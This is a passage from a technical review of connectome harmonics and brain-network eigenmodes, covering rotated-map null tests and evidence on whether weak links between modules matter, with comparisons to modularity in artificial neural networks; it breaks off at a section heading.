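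They built one graph for each of 10 people. Each graph had 20,484 mesh points. Every point was linked to its six nearest neighbours, and each streamline added a link between the points nearest its two ends. All links had weight 1. To compare a harmonic with a network, they computed the mutual information between the two, which is zero if the harmonic's value at a point gives no information about whether the point belongs to the network. To estimate the chance level, they randomised each person's long-range links 2,000 times, left the surface links in place, and recomputed the harmonics.

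The default mode network matched the ninth harmonic, give or take two, better than chance in the group average and in each of the 10 people. The visual, somatomotor and limbic networks matched only low harmonics. The control network and the two attention networks matched harmonics scattered over a broad range, so no single mode corresponds to any of them. These six networks varied more from person to person than the default mode network.

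Atasoy and colleagues then rebuilt each network as a weighted sum of harmonics. The error dropped sharply within the lowest 0.1 per cent of the harmonics (about 20), but more slowly for the control and attention networks, over the lowest 1.2 per cent (about 250).

Harmonics can match a brain network better than chance and still match it only loosely. In *Robustness of connectome harmonics to local gray matter and long-range white matter*, Naze, Proix and colleagues (2021) found a mutual information of about 0.05 between the default mode network and the best harmonics, and they report that this agrees with the values of Atasoy and colleagues. If the network covers a fifth of the cortex, a perfect match would score 0.50 with natural logarithms or 0.72 with base 2, so the best harmonics supply about a tenth of the possible information or less.

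Atasoy and colleagues also simulated excitatory and inhibitory activity spreading by diffusion along the connectome. The activity organised itself into oscillating patterns for a wide range of diffusion speeds, and the speeds determined which harmonics grew. The simulation shows that brain-like dynamics could produce harmonics, but its diffusion uses the same Laplacian that defines the harmonics, so it is not independent evidence that real brains produce them.

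### Local and long-range links

Naze and colleagues studied which links the match depends on. They combined a template surface of 20,000 points with more than 20 million streamlines from 169 people. They included a long-range link in the graph if its number of streamlines exceeded a threshold, and gave every included link a weight of 1. Raising the threshold therefore removed the weakest links first, meaning those with the fewest streamlines.

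The match with the default mode network generally improved as they deleted the weak links, and it improved quickly when they deleted the longest tracks first. When they deleted the shortest tracks first, it stayed low until about 60 per cent were gone. Deleting surface links worsened the match once more than a tenth of them were gone, or more than a twentieth if they deleted the shortest first.

In a graph where every link has weight 1, a connection with a handful of streamlines counts as much as one with thousands. Deleting the weakest links therefore also corrects their excess weight, so its effect on the score doesn't establish that weak long-range links are just noise. The score also measures only resemblance to a functional network, not how the brain combines information from several networks. Randomising the long-range links within each hemisphere did lower the score significantly.

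Links between the hemispheres behaved much as the theory of weakly coupled modules predicts. Randomising them did not significantly change the match, and deleting up to half of them had no strong effect. When Naze and colleagues deleted all of them, two eigenvalues became zero, one for each disconnected hemisphere, and the rest came in pairs. As in the two-triangle graph, patterns within each part survived changes that would greatly alter the exchange between the parts.

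### Activity that follows the wiring and activity that does not

Preti and Van De Ville decomposed the activity itself into harmonics, rather than comparing the harmonics with fixed maps of networks. They divided the cortex into 360 regions and wrote the activity at each moment, one number per region, as a weighted sum of the 360 harmonics. The squared weight of a harmonic is its energy. Averaged over time, energy was concentrated in the low harmonics, which means strongly connected regions tended to have similar activity.

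Preti and Van De Ville then split the spectrum into two parts with equal energy. The split fell at harmonic 21, so a small fraction of the harmonics carried half of the energy. They call activity in the low part coupled to structure and activity in the high part decoupled. In the two-triangle graph, activity that is equal within each triangle would be entirely coupled, while activity that differs within a triangle but averages to zero over it would be entirely decoupled.

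For each region they computed the ratio of decoupled to coupled activity, called the structural-decoupling index. A region's position in the graph affects this ratio even if its activity is random, so they compared it with the ratio for randomized activity. To randomize the activity, they flipped the sign of each harmonic's weight at random and rebuilt the activity from the results. This preserves how much of each harmonic is present but destroys the particular combinations that occur in a real brain.

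In the sign-flipped data, the most coupled regions were in the densely connected core of the connectome. In the real data, visual, auditory and somatomotor regions were more coupled than in the sign-flipped data, while parietal, temporal and orbitofrontal regions, which serve functions such as memory and emotion, were less coupled. A second scan of the same people gave much the same map of the index, with a correlation of 0.90.

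Preti and Van De Ville also added up each region's functional links (the correlations between its activity and that of other regions) and compared this total with the region's total structural connectivity. The correlation between the two totals was 0.93 in the sign-flipped data but only 0.46 in the real data. The wiring and the energy of each harmonic are thus not enough to predict which regions will be active together.

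Activity called "decoupled" varies sharply across strong links, but it can still depend on the wiring. Preti and Van De Ville point out that measurement noise spread evenly over the harmonics would raise the index, so noise can also look like decoupling.

### Which harmonics people share

A mode that reflects how the brain is organised should appear in more than one brain. Sipes, Nagarajan and Raj (2024), in *Integrative, segregative, and degenerate harmonics of the structural connectome*, tested this in 50 healthy young adults, using connectomes with 214 regions and links weighted by streamline count. When they ordered each person's modes by eigenvalue, only the first few agreed between people. They then matched each person's modes one to one with those of the average connectome, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. After this, the modes at both ends of the spectrum agreed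 well, but those in the middle still did not.

Matching selects for similarity, so it was bound to improve the agreement somewhat. Sipes and colleagues therefore repeated the matching on connectomes with randomised link weights. The harmonics of these networks did not match, and the agreement in the real data was highly significant by comparison.

They explain the pattern by the spacing of the eigenvalues. The gap of an eigenvalue is its distance to the nearest other one:

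Gap(λᵢ) = min |λᵢ − λⱼ| over all j ≠ i.

Individual gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues are erratic, so Sipes and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the ordered eigenvalues and took its slope, which they call the gap-spectrum. The curve is steeper where neighbouring eigenvalues are farther apart. They placed one boundary at the first peak in the gap-spectrum's rate of change and another at the last trough, then assigned each harmonic to a regime by majority vote across the 50 people's spectra.

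| Regime | Harmonics | Eigenvalues | Gaps | Agreement between people | Stability under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrative | 1–26 | low | wide | high | highest |
| Degenerate | 27–187 | intermediate | narrow | low | lowest |
| Segregative | 188–214 | high | wide | high | intermediate |

"Degenerate" comes from physics, where it describes modes with the same eigenvalue. To test stability, Sipes and colleagues added random noise to each person's connectome, recomputed the harmonics and measured how much they changed. Stability correlated with the gap-spectrum (0.66 on average), as expected from the Davis–Kahan theorem.

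The other two regimes are named for their spatial form. Integrative harmonics extend over the whole brain, and segregative ones are close to zero except in small clusters. Sipes and colleagues also rebuilt an approximate connectome from the harmonics of each regime alone. The integrative version had the highest global efficiency, a measure of integration that is higher when paths between nodes are shorter. The segregative version had the most pronounced clusters.

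The lowest integrative harmonics are also the modes that spectral clustering uses to separate modules. The second mode of the two-triangle graph shows that these two descriptions are compatible. Calling such a mode integrative emphasises that it extends across the brain, but doesn't show that the brain uses it to combine information.

Sipes and colleagues compared the harmonics with functional networks and found that no network was purely integrative. The limbic network fell almost entirely in the segregative regime, and the default mode network was spread about equally over all three regimes. This fits poorly with the study by Atasoy and colleagues, which linked the default mode network to a single low harmonic. However, the methods differ, because Sipes and colleagues used far fewer nodes, kept the link weights, and squared the harmonics, which discards their signs.

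The agreement at both ends and the harmonics' spatial form also appeared in a second group of 220 people aged 18 to 75, studied with a different atlas, scanning method and processing method. Sipes and colleagues warn that the degenerate regime may depend on how the links are weighted, and that other criteria could put the boundaries elsewhere.

In *Spectral organization of individualized connectome harmonics across brain structure, function and cognition*, Bolton, Schöttner Sieler and colleagues (2026) computed separate harmonics for each of 875 people, using 216 cortical regions. Agreement between people again followed a U shape, high for the lowest 5 per cent of harmonics, low in the middle and higher at the top. When they gave every link the same weight, or scrambled which regions the links joined, the harmonics no longer concentrated on a few regions. This concentration therefore depends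 on both the link weights and which regions are linked.

To make use of the unreliable harmonics in the middle of the spectrum, Bolton and colleagues grouped harmonics that resembled each other across people into 19 families. Families at the ends of the spectrum had 2 to 6 members, while those in the middle had 18 to 45 and did not always consist of neighbouring harmonics. Similarity between people was on average 0.34 higher within families than between them, on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose the number 19 by judgement from the clustering tree, which also contains coarser and finer groupings.

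They then tried to predict four behavioural scores from connectomes rebuilt with more and more harmonics. They could predict cognition, but not mental health, processing speed or substance use. The first two families of harmonics predicted cognition on their own, and adding the seventh made predictions worse.

The families are another reason to choose k at a gap when clustering an artificial network, because a cut-off within a family would separate nearly interchangeable modes. The high end of the spectrum is less useful in artificial networks than in the brain. A plain layered network is bipartite, so every mode of its normalised Laplacian with eigenvalue λ has a counterpart with eigenvalue 2 − λ, identical except for reversed signs in every second layer. The highest modes therefore repeat the lowest ones, whereas in the brain they contain distinct patterns.

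### Brain shape against brain wiring

Pang, Aquino and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric constraints on human brain function*, questioned whether the wiring is needed at all. They computed modes from the shape of the cortical surface alone, using the Laplace–Beltrami operator, the counterpart of the graph Laplacian for curved surfaces. They reasoned from neural field theory, which treats the cortex as a continuous sheet through which waves of activity travel. In the version they use, connection strength depends only on distance and falls off roughly exponentially. If that is a good approximation, the shape of the sheet should largely determine the patterns of activity.

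They tested this on scans of 255 people, using recordings at rest and 47 maps of activity during tasks. They rebuilt the activity from up to 200 modes and correlated the result with the original. For the resting recordings, they compared tables of how strongly each pair of regions fluctuated together. Geometric modes did better overall than connectome modes, reaching a correlation of at least 0.38 with 10 modes and 0.80 with about 100. Connectome modes appeared to do better only with fewer than ten modes, where accuracy was low for both.

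Pang and colleagues also made a random artificial connectome in which the probability of a link fell exponentially with distance. Its modes did nearly as well as the geometric ones and better than those of the measured connectome. The researchers concluded that geometry is a more fundamental constraint on brain activity than the complex wiring between regions.

The measured connectome, however, was rough. It kept only 0.1 per cent of the possible links and weighted them equally, although a denser version did not change the ranking. In *Eigenmodes of the brain*, Mansour L., Behjat and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the same people's connectomes using tractography that reduced gyral bias, the tendency of streamlines to end on the crests of the cortical folds instead of in the grooves. They also smoothed the connectome to allow for errors in where streamlines end, and kept 10 per cent of the links,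 with their weights. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against number of modes, in per cent, as they improved the connectome.

| Source of the modes | Rest | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Connectome of Pang and colleagues, equal weights, 0.1% of links | 65.7 | 78.2 |
| Equal weights, 1% of links | 71.7 | 81.6 |
| Equal weights, 1% of links, adjusted for cortical folding | 73.1 | 82.9 |
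| New tractography, equal weights, 1% of links | 74.2 | 83.1 |
| New tractography, smoothed, weights kept, 10% of links | 74.8 | 84.0 |
| Cortical shape | 75.5 | 83.1 |

The final connectome modes and the geometric modes perform about equally well, with geometry slightly ahead at rest and the connectome slightly ahead in tasks. Mansour L. and colleagues consider the differences too small to say which is better. They name using weights and controlling gyral bias as the most important improvements. In the sequence shown here, though, the largest gain came from raising the share of links from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the last step, which added the weights, contributed less than one point. A step's contribution may depend on which steps precede it, since there is less for the weights to correct once the graph contains the right links.

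Removing the long streamlines had little effect on accuracy overall, but did reduce it when only a few modes were used. Removing the short ones soon lowered accuracy, especially with many modes. These results are expected mathematically, because the lowest modes describe differences between distant parts of the brain and so are affected most by long links, while short links shape the finer patterns.

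Short links also help to explain why the two kinds of modes perform alike. Nearby regions have stronger connections, so a model of the surface indirectly includes much of the wiring. But each kind accounted for some variation in activity that the other missed. Researchers compute geometric modes for each hemisphere separately, so these modes leave out the connections between hemispheres, which is why *Spectral normative modeling of brain structure* (2025) uses connectome modes.

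Mansour L. and colleagues note that other researchers have read Pang's paper as a contest between shape and wiring, even if its authors did not intend one. In *Structural Eigenmodes of the Brain to Improve the Source Localization of EEG*, Siu, Karoly and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on this question as conflicting and add a comparison of their own. They simulated epileptic seizures spreading along one person's connectome, then reconstructed the activity from geometric modes and from connectome modes. The geometric modes did slightly better even though the activity had spread along the connectome, so reconstruction accuracy evidently cannot be used to identify the structure that produced the activity.

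### The rotated-map test

In *Commentary on Pang et al. (2023) Nature*, Faskowitz, Moyer and colleagues (2023) tested whether the modes fit real maps of brain activity better than randomly rotated copies, as they should if they capture something specific about how the brain works. They projected each of seven maps of task activity onto a sphere, rotated the sphere at random and projected the map back onto the cortex, repeating this 5,000 times for each map. A rotated map has patches of the same size and smoothness as the original, but they lie over different regions.

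The geometric modes and the connectome modes from Pang's study each fitted the rotated maps about as well as they fitted the real maps. Faskowitz and colleagues also computed modes for other surfaces, including a sphere and 100 random bulbous shapes, and these modes fitted the real activity about as well as the modes of the cortex did.

A ring of 100 nodes, each with equal links to its two neighbours, shows how this can happen. The ring has no modules. Suppose activity is 1 on fifty consecutive nodes and −1 on the other fifty. The two lowest modes after the constant one are single waves around the ring, a quarter-turn apart. Together they reproduce the activity with a correlation of 0.90, and the lowest six raise this to 0.95. Shifting the activity by any number of nodes gives exactly the same correlations, because the modes can represent any pattern that varies slowly enough. Someone who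 saw only the correlations might wrongly conclude that the modes correspond to two modules.

Something similar holds for a sphere. Its modes come in groups of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and rotating a pattern only redistributes its weight among the modes within each group. The first 14 groups contain 196 modes, which would reconstruct a map and its rotated copy equally well. The cortex is not a sphere, and *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* (2025) notes that cortical modes in the same group have similar but not identical wavelengths. Even so, one would expect 200 of them to reconstruct a smooth map almost equally well whatever its position.

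Faskowitz and colleagues found an important exception to this result when they tried two other ways of randomising maps while preserving their smoothness. The low geometric modes still fitted random maps as well as real ones, but adding higher modes made the fit better for real maps than for random ones. The finer modes may therefore contain some information specific to the brain. The test also used connectome modes from the rough connectome, because Mansour L. and colleagues didn't publish their improved version until the following year. The improved modes might work better or worse for distinguishing real maps from rotated ones.

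Faskowitz and colleagues raise a separate objection to the idea that shape is enough. Damage to white matter leaves the surface of the brain intact but can change behaviour and thought immediately. Cutting the fibres between the hemispheres, for instance, changes how activity in the two halves is related. Reconstruction compares patterns in an undamaged brain, so it cannot show what a connection does, which requires disturbing the connection.

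### Null models for artificial networks

The same mistake would be easy to make with an artificial network. One could record every neuron's output for some input and reconstruct that pattern from the lowest modes of the weight graph. Outputs often differ in average size from layer to layer, and modes that vary with layer depth would reproduce those differences. The reconstruction could then be quite accurate even if the network had no modules.

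A fairer test would shuffle the recorded outputs among the neurons within each layer and rebuild the pattern again. This keeps the differences between layers but breaks any correspondence between activity and modules. In the brain, such shuffling would be too weak a test, because it would also destroy the smoothness across neighbouring regions, and almost any set of smooth modes would then fit the real maps better than the shuffled ones. Neurons in a dense layer have no such neighbours, but they do differ in total link strength, and a neuron with large incoming weights may also have large outputs. Shuffling only among neurons of similar strength would guard against mistaking this effect for a module.

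One can also randomise the graph instead of the activity. Atasoy and colleagues rewired long-range links and left the surface unchanged, and Filan and colleagues shuffled weights within layers. Both randomised graphs keep the feature that could produce slow modes without modules, which is the surface in the brain and the sequence of layers in the artificial network.

The randomisation has to change the quantity being tested. Preti and Van De Ville flip the signs of harmonic weights, which leaves the energy of every harmonic unchanged. They could use this to find which regions are unusually coupled, but not to test whether activity as a whole favours low harmonics. If sign flipping were used to test how accurately the lowest 20 modes reconstruct the data, the total error would be the same for real and randomised data, no matter how modular the network was.

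If real activity fits the modes better than shuffled activity does, the neurons' outputs follow the pattern of the weights to some extent. The clusters might still not be functional modules, because the neurons in a cluster might do several unrelated jobs or share one job with neurons in other clusters.

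## Weak links between modules in brain networks

Comparing eigenmodes with brain activity doesn't show what the links between modules contribute. The idea that weak links hold a modular network together comes from sociology. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) defines the strength of a tie between two people by how much time they spend together, how emotionally intense the tie is, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange.

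Suppose Anna has strong ties to Ben and Clara. Both spend much of their time with her, so they will probably meet, and both resemble her, so they will probably get on. Granovetter simplifies this by assuming that Ben and Clara always have at least a weak tie. He defines a bridge as a tie that provides the only path between two people. Under his assumption, the strong tie between Anna and Ben can't be a bridge, because they are also connected through Clara. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has another strong tie, which is unlikely in a large network. Bridges are therefore almost always weak, although a weak tie need not be a bridge.

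True bridges are rare in large networks, so Granovetter extends the argument to local bridges, whose loss would force a detour of at least three steps. In one of his diagrams, the detour takes 13 steps. He predicts that losing the average weak tie would harm transmission more than losing the average strong one. Earlier data on friendship choices in 651 groups supported the rule about triads, but most studies of how innovations spread had not recorded weak ties. Watts, in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, describes Granovetter's paper as almost entirely qualitative.

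The argument assumes that transmission depends on the number and length of the paths between people, not on the strength of each tie, so a weak tie passes on a rumour as well as a strong one. Much of the disagreement about weak links in the brain is about whether a similar assumption holds there.

The rule about triads fails in a plain layered network of artificial neurons. Two neurons in the same layer have no link to each other, even if both have strong links to the same neuron in the next layer. The weight graph therefore contains no triangles, so Granovetter's reasoning gives no reason to expect the links between its modules to be weak.

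### Lowering a threshold until modules merge

Gallos, Makse and Sigman (2011), in *A small-world of weak ties provides optimal global integration of self-similar modules*, applied the idea to brain activity. Sixteen people in a scanner responded to a visual stimulus with the right hand and to a sound with the left. The two stimuli were 0, 300, 900 or 1,200 milliseconds apart. For each voxel, a small cube of the scanned brain, the researchers calculated the signal's phase, which describes its timing. They then correlated the phases of every pair of voxels over 40 trials, which gave 64 tables of correlations, one for each person at each interval.

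The researchers turned a table of correlations into a graph by linking two voxels if their correlation was above a threshold p. At a very high threshold, the voxels form separate clusters, which merge as the threshold is lowered and links are added. If the links were placed at random, one very large cluster would form at a single critical threshold. In the brain data, the largest cluster grew in a series of jumps as it absorbed other large clusters. In one person, clusters in the medial and lateral parts of the occipital cortex, which processes vision, merged at a threshold of 0.979. A cluster in the anterior cingulate, a region involved in cognitive control, stayed separate down to much lower thresholds. At about 0.94, a single cluster included motor, visual and auditory regions.

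Gallos and colleagues took the three largest clusters at the first jump in each graph, which gave them 192 modules of at least 1,000 voxels. The number of voxels N in a module grows with its diameter r according to

N ∝ r^(d_f), with d_f = 2.1 ± 0.1.

A module twice as wide has about 4.3 times as many voxels, whereas a solid block would have eight times as many. Paths inside the modules are long. In one module of 4,097 voxels, two voxels are on average 42 links apart, and the farthest pair is 139 apart. In a small-world network, by contrast, the typical path length grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Gallos and colleagues estimate that such a network would need about 10¹⁰⁰ nodes to have paths of 100 links. The modules are also fractal, meaning that they consist of smaller submodules with the same structure.

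When Gallos and colleagues rewired about 1 per cent of a module's links at random, keeping each voxel's number of links, the resulting shortcuts made paths much shorter and the submodules disappeared. Clustering, the tendency of a voxel's neighbours to be linked to each other, stayed high. They conclude that short paths and strong modularity can't coexist at the same level of link strength.

How large the loss of modularity looks depends on how it is measured. The researchers define modularity as the number of links inside a submodule divided by the number leaving it, averaged over the submodules. Suppose a submodule has 200 internal links and 2 outgoing ones, which gives a ratio of 100. Rewiring 1 per cent of the internal links typically leaves 198 internal links and 6 outgoing ones, so the ratio falls to 33. But the share of link-ends that leave the submodule, which is its term in the normalised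 cut, rises only from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. The researchers also define submodules by path length, so shortcuts change which voxels are grouped together. Spectral clustering might still find the original groups after the rewiring.

Their proposed solution is that strong links form the modules and slightly weaker ones provide the shortcuts. In the person described above, three modules were separate at a threshold of 0.98 and had merged at 0.975. Gallos and colleagues measured the physical length of the links and found that the share longer than r falls as

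P(length > r) ∝ r^(−(α − 1)), with α = 3.1 ± 0.1.

Links longer than 40 millimetres are therefore about 4.3 times rarer than links longer than 20. Theory predicts a small world if α is below 2d_f, which is 4.2 here. For a fixed total length of wire, it also predicts that paths are shortest when α = d_f + 1, or 3.1, which matches the measured value. If α is higher, most shortcuts are too short to save many steps, and if it is lower, a few long shortcuts use up the wire.

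The optimum holds only if signals take the shortest route through the whole network, which requires a complete map. If routing at each node uses only that node's own links and the location of the target, the best value is α = d_f, or 2.1. Gallos and colleagues consider it an open question how neurons could have the necessary routing information. They also found that correlation falls with distance as a power law, so link lengths could follow a power law without any optimisation.

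### What the correlations can show

These results show that slightly weaker correlations join the modules and shorten the paths between them, but they don't establish that weak links account for most of the brain's integration. "Weak" here describes a link's rank relative to others, and links that count as weak at one merger count as strong at the next. A correlation of 0.975 is still high, and Gallos and colleagues say they can typically distinguish values only if they differ by at least 0.005, which is the gap between 0.975 and 0.98. In a weighted graph, these weak and strong links would have almost the same weight.

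The conflict between modules and short paths also comes partly from thresholding, which makes every link either present or absent. A weighted graph can have both modules and short paths because the links between its modules can be present but weak. In the two-triangle graph, each node is one step from every other node, yet the second eigenmode separates the triangles perfectly.

A correlation between two voxels also doesn't show that a fibre joins them. If voxel A correlates with B at 0.98, and B with C at 0.98, then A and C must correlate at 0.92 or more, whether or not they are directly connected. *Quantifying the influence of biophysical factors in shaping brain communication* (2025) reports that correlations are stronger between regions with an anatomical connection than between those without one, so a weaker correlation is less likely to reflect a direct connection. Gallos and colleagues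 measured numbers of steps and distances in millimetres, but not the information that passed along a link or the effect of blocking it.

The researchers also note that the fractal modules might reflect blood vessels, because functional MRI measures blood and the arteries of the cortex form branching networks that look fractal over distances of millimetres to centimetres. To reduce the influence of the smallest vessels, they doubled the spacing between voxels, which cut the number of voxels to an eighth, and obtained the same exponents. They could not readily test the influence of larger vessels.

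### Weak links in the anatomy

Anatomical data avoid some of these problems. Barjuan, Zheng and Serrano (2025), in *The multiscale self-similarity of the weighted human brain connectome*, examined 84 human connectomes from diffusion MRI, each at five resolutions from about 82 to 1,014 regions. They found the modules without using the link weights, so the method couldn't favour weak links when placing module borders. They then took the weakest few per cent of links and compared the share of these that ran between modules with the share among all links. They repeated this for larger and larger percentages to get what they call the weak-ties spectrum.

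In an example from the first set of 40 people, the weakest 1 per cent of links ran between modules twice as often as links in general. This excess shrank as the analysis included stronger links. The pattern appeared at all five resolutions and with two other ways of finding modules. In most of the other 44 people, the share of links running between modules stayed almost constant up to the weakest 10 per cent and then fell.

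The weakest links are twice as likely as links overall to run between modules, but many still lie inside them. If 30 per cent of all links run between modules, for example, then 60 per cent of the weakest do, and the other 40 per cent lie inside modules. Part of the excess may come from how Barjuan and colleagues define weight. They divide each streamline's contribution by its length, so a streamline of 100 millimetres adds a fifth as much weight as one of 20, and links between modules tend to be longer. Length probably can't explain the whole pattern, since the weights range over four orders of magnitude.

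Granovetter's claim about where weak ties lie therefore holds fairly well for human connectomes, but his claim that they matter more is harder to confirm. The best anatomical evidence comes from tract tracing, in which researchers inject a tracer into one region of an animal's brain and see where the axons carry it. *Statistical Analysis of Tract-Tracing Experiments Demonstrates a Dense, Complex Cortical Network* (Ypma and Bullmore, 2016) used 127 injections into the mouse cortex. Software measured the tracer in each region, but experts who checked 20 of the experiments rejected 48 per cent of its detections. Ypma and Bullmore therefore estimated how strong a false signal could be in each region and analysed the weak links that exceeded this level.

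An estimated 73 per cent of the possible links within a hemisphere exist. The weakest measurable ones are about a million times weaker than the strongest and probably consist of one or a few axons. Compared with the strongest 5 per cent of links, the weakest 5 per cent cover longer distances and are arranged more randomly. Long links take a lot of resources to build and maintain, and Betzel and Bassett (2017), in *The specificity and robustness of long-distance connections in weighted, interareal connectomes*, assume that their function must justify those resources. This argument is weaker for the weakest links, because a single axon needs few resources.

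Ypma and Bullmore measured integration by global efficiency, which is 1 divided by the shortest path length between two regions, averaged over all pairs. Each link's length is 1 divided by its weight. The strongest links, equivalent to 7.5 per cent of all possible ones, were enough to connect every region and give maximal efficiency. Adding the rest barely changed efficiency. But when they gave every link the same weight, efficiency kept rising until they had added them all.

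The difference arises because a link's length is defined as the reciprocal of its weight. A link of weight 1 has length 1, while a link of weight 0.00001 has length 100,000. Almost any detour over strong links is shorter, so the weak link is never on a shortest path. If all links count equally, the weak link has length 1 and is shorter than every detour.

The mouse cortex also differs from the two-triangle graph in that strong links already connect all its regions. In the two-triangle graph, weak links set the diffusion time because nothing else joins the triangles. Ypma and Bullmore think stronger links are probably more important, though no one knows how strong a link must be to matter. They suggest that the faintest links may help to integrate information, or may simply be left over from development, when the brain grows too many connections and then removes most of the unneeded ones.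 In the macaque, the weaker links follow a more specific anatomical pattern, but these are roughly the weakest 36 per cent of links.

### Simulated lesions

A more direct approach is to simulate deleting a link from a connectome and recompute the network's properties. In *Simulated rich club lesioning in brain networks*, de Reus and van den Heuvel (2014) did this one link at a time in a network of 219 regions, averaged over 215 people. They defined hubs as the 15 per cent of regions with the most links.

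The study used two measures. Communicability, designed to reflect communication, counts all routes between two regions and gives shorter routes more weight. The second is designed to reflect integration between 11 functional networks. The table gives the average change in each measure from deleting one link.

| Deleted link | Communicability | Integration of functional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Between two hubs | −3.8% | −0.26% |
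| Between a hub and another region | −1.6% | −0.17% |
| Between two other regions | −0.4% | −0.11% |

Links between hubs did not affect average path length as strongly, because another route of the same length often remained. The order was reversed for a measure based on diffusion, which counts the steps a random walker needs. Links between two ordinary regions then mattered most, probably because a region with few links becomes much harder to reach when it loses one. Which links integrate the brain therefore depends on how signals are assumed to travel. De Reus and van den Heuvel consider communicability a plausible compromise, since brain signals probably neither follow only the shortest path nor move at random.

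These simulations grouped links by the regions they connected, not by their weight or whether they crossed between modules, so they don't test weak links directly. Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, come closer to the question by deleting whole regions from a network of 998 regions. When they always removed the region with the greatest total link weight, the network stayed in one piece until about three quarters of the regions were gone. When they removed the region that lay on the most shortest paths, it broke apart after 164 deletions. A region's total link weight is a poor guide to how much it helps hold the network together.

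Alstott and colleagues also simulated brain activity after removing 50 neighbouring regions, about 5 per cent of the cortex. One lesion near the midline significantly changed 26,384 of the nearly 500,000 correlations between regions, while a lesion in the visual cortex changed 1,621. For this simulation they compressed the link strengths, which originally ranged over several orders of magnitude, into a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so most links had strengths between 0.4 and 0.6. The results show that the location of damage matters, but they provide little evidence about weak links because the model had very few of them.

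Real lesions have similar effects. *Altered topology of large-scale structural brain networks in chronic stroke* (Cheng, Schlemm and colleagues, 2019) compared 17 stroke patients with 21 healthy people. The lesions were small, with a median volume of 0.8 millilitres, and lay mostly below the cortex. The patients' connectomes had lower global efficiency and higher modularity, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to damage to long fibre tracts between distant regions. These changes did not correlate significantly with the patients' grip strength or arm movement. A stroke also cuts both strong and weak links, so we can't attribute the loss of integration to the weak ones.

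### False links between modules

Some weak links in human connectomes may not exist, because tractography can join two regions that no fibre connects. *Building connectomes using diffusion MRI* (2017) reports an area under the curve of 0.7 to 0.8 when researchers check tractography against tracers in animals. This is roughly the chance that a real connection scores higher than an absent one, and guessing would give 0.5.

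Zalesky, Fornito and colleagues (2016), in *Connectome sensitivity or specificity*, studied the effects of missing and false links in brain networks. According to *Estimating the impact of structural directionality* (2018), they simulated missing links by deleting existing ones, and false links by joining unconnected regions. The false links fell mostly between modules, so they distorted clustering, efficiency and modularity at least twice as much as missing links did.

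When modules have few links between them, adding false links at random changes the number of those links more than deleting as many real links does. For example, a network of ten modules with ten regions each has 450 pairs of regions within modules and 4,500 between them. If half of the pairs within modules and 1 per cent of those between them are linked, the network has 225 links within modules and 45 between them. Adding 27 false links at random would put about 26 between modules, since 95 per cent of the unlinked pairs are there, and raise the number of links between modules from 45 to about 71. Deleting 27 real links at random would remove only four or five of the 45.

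Inferred brain networks can have more false links between modules than within them simply because more pairs of unconnected regions lie between modules. *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* (2021) finds more false links between groups than within them in networks inferred from simulated activity, but usually a lower rate per absent link.

This weakens the case for weak links in human connectomes. If all links are weighted equally, a false link between two modules looks like one of Granovetter's bridges. It shortens many paths and makes the network seem more integrated than it is. But deleting weak links to remove errors may also remove real bridges, and tractography already misses many of those. *Diffusion MRI-based cortical connectome reconstruction* (2018) finds that tractography often misses connections between distant regions, and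 notes that these may include important links between modules. The faint links in the mouse brain also show that very weak connections can be real.

### How much a weak link counts

Civier, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Is removal of weak connections necessary for graph-theoretical analysis...?*, asked whether deleting weak links makes any difference. They built weighted connectomes of 84 regions for 100 people, with 90 per cent of possible links present on average. They then deleted links, starting with the weakest, and tracked six measures, including global efficiency and modularity.

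In every person, global efficiency stayed exactly the same until only a quarter of the possible links remained, so no shortest path can have used any of the links deleted by then. Efficiency had fallen by 5 per cent only when 6.5 per cent of the possible links were left. Modularity was more sensitive and had changed by 5 per cent when a quarter remained. Civier and colleagues also split the 100 people into two groups at random, pruned links in only one group, and tested whether the groups differed. They repeated this 1,000 times. Deleting up to about 70 to 90 per cent of the links, depending on the measure, had no consistent significant effect.

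Civier and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of link strengths. The weakest 80 per cent of links had strengths up to about 1,000, while the rest reached about 90,000. They recommend keeping the weak links, because deleting them requires an arbitrary threshold and brings no benefit. The same result implies that weak links, real or false, contribute almost nothing to these measures.

The conclusion may not extend to diffusion, in which parallel links add up. In the two-triangle graph, deleting eight of the nine cross links raises the shortest path lengths between the triangles only from 100 to at most 102, but it raises the diffusion time about ninefold, from 16.7 to about 150. Many weak links can matter together even if none of them is on a shortest path. Whether they do in the brain depends on their share of the total weight between modules.

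*Overlooked weak structural connections support human cognition under nonlinear connectome scaling* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that a link's influence is proportional to its measured weight. It replaces each weight w with w^β, which leaves the weights unchanged when β is 1 and makes all existing links count equally when β is 0, as in Granovetter's argument. At β = 0.7, a link with a thousandth of another's weight has about 1/126 of its influence. In the two-triangle graph, β = 0.7 would raise the weight of the cross links from 0.01 to 0.04 and shorten the diffusion time from 16.7 to 4.2, without changing the eigenmodes.

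Wang and colleagues used the connectomes of 999 people to predict their scores on cognitive tests, choosing β on different data from those they used to test the predictions. The best value was about 0.70 for general cognitive ability and 0.60 for memory. Both gave somewhat better predictions than β = 1, with p-values of 0.037 and 0.032 after correction for overlap between the training sets. For crystallised intelligence, which reflects acquired knowledge, the best value was close to 1. They could not predict processing speed.

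They then rewired weak links, which they defined as all but the strongest 10 per cent. Predictions became worse as they rewired more of these links. Rewiring weak links between modules seemed to worsen predictions of general ability and memory more than rewiring the same number within modules. This comparison bears most closely on integration, but it is at best a hint, because after the same correction its p-values were 0.52 for general ability and 0.06 for memory.

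False links don't easily explain the gain from a lower β. The gain persisted when Wang and colleagues filtered out many of the likely false links, and stricter filtering that also changed the weights made predictions worse. However, a weak link could help predict cognition even if the brain doesn't use it to combine information, because it might just vary between people together with something else that affects cognition. Wang and colleagues also found that disturbing the strongest links harmed predictions more than disturbing an equal proportion of the weakest links.

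## Measuring modules in the weights of trained networks

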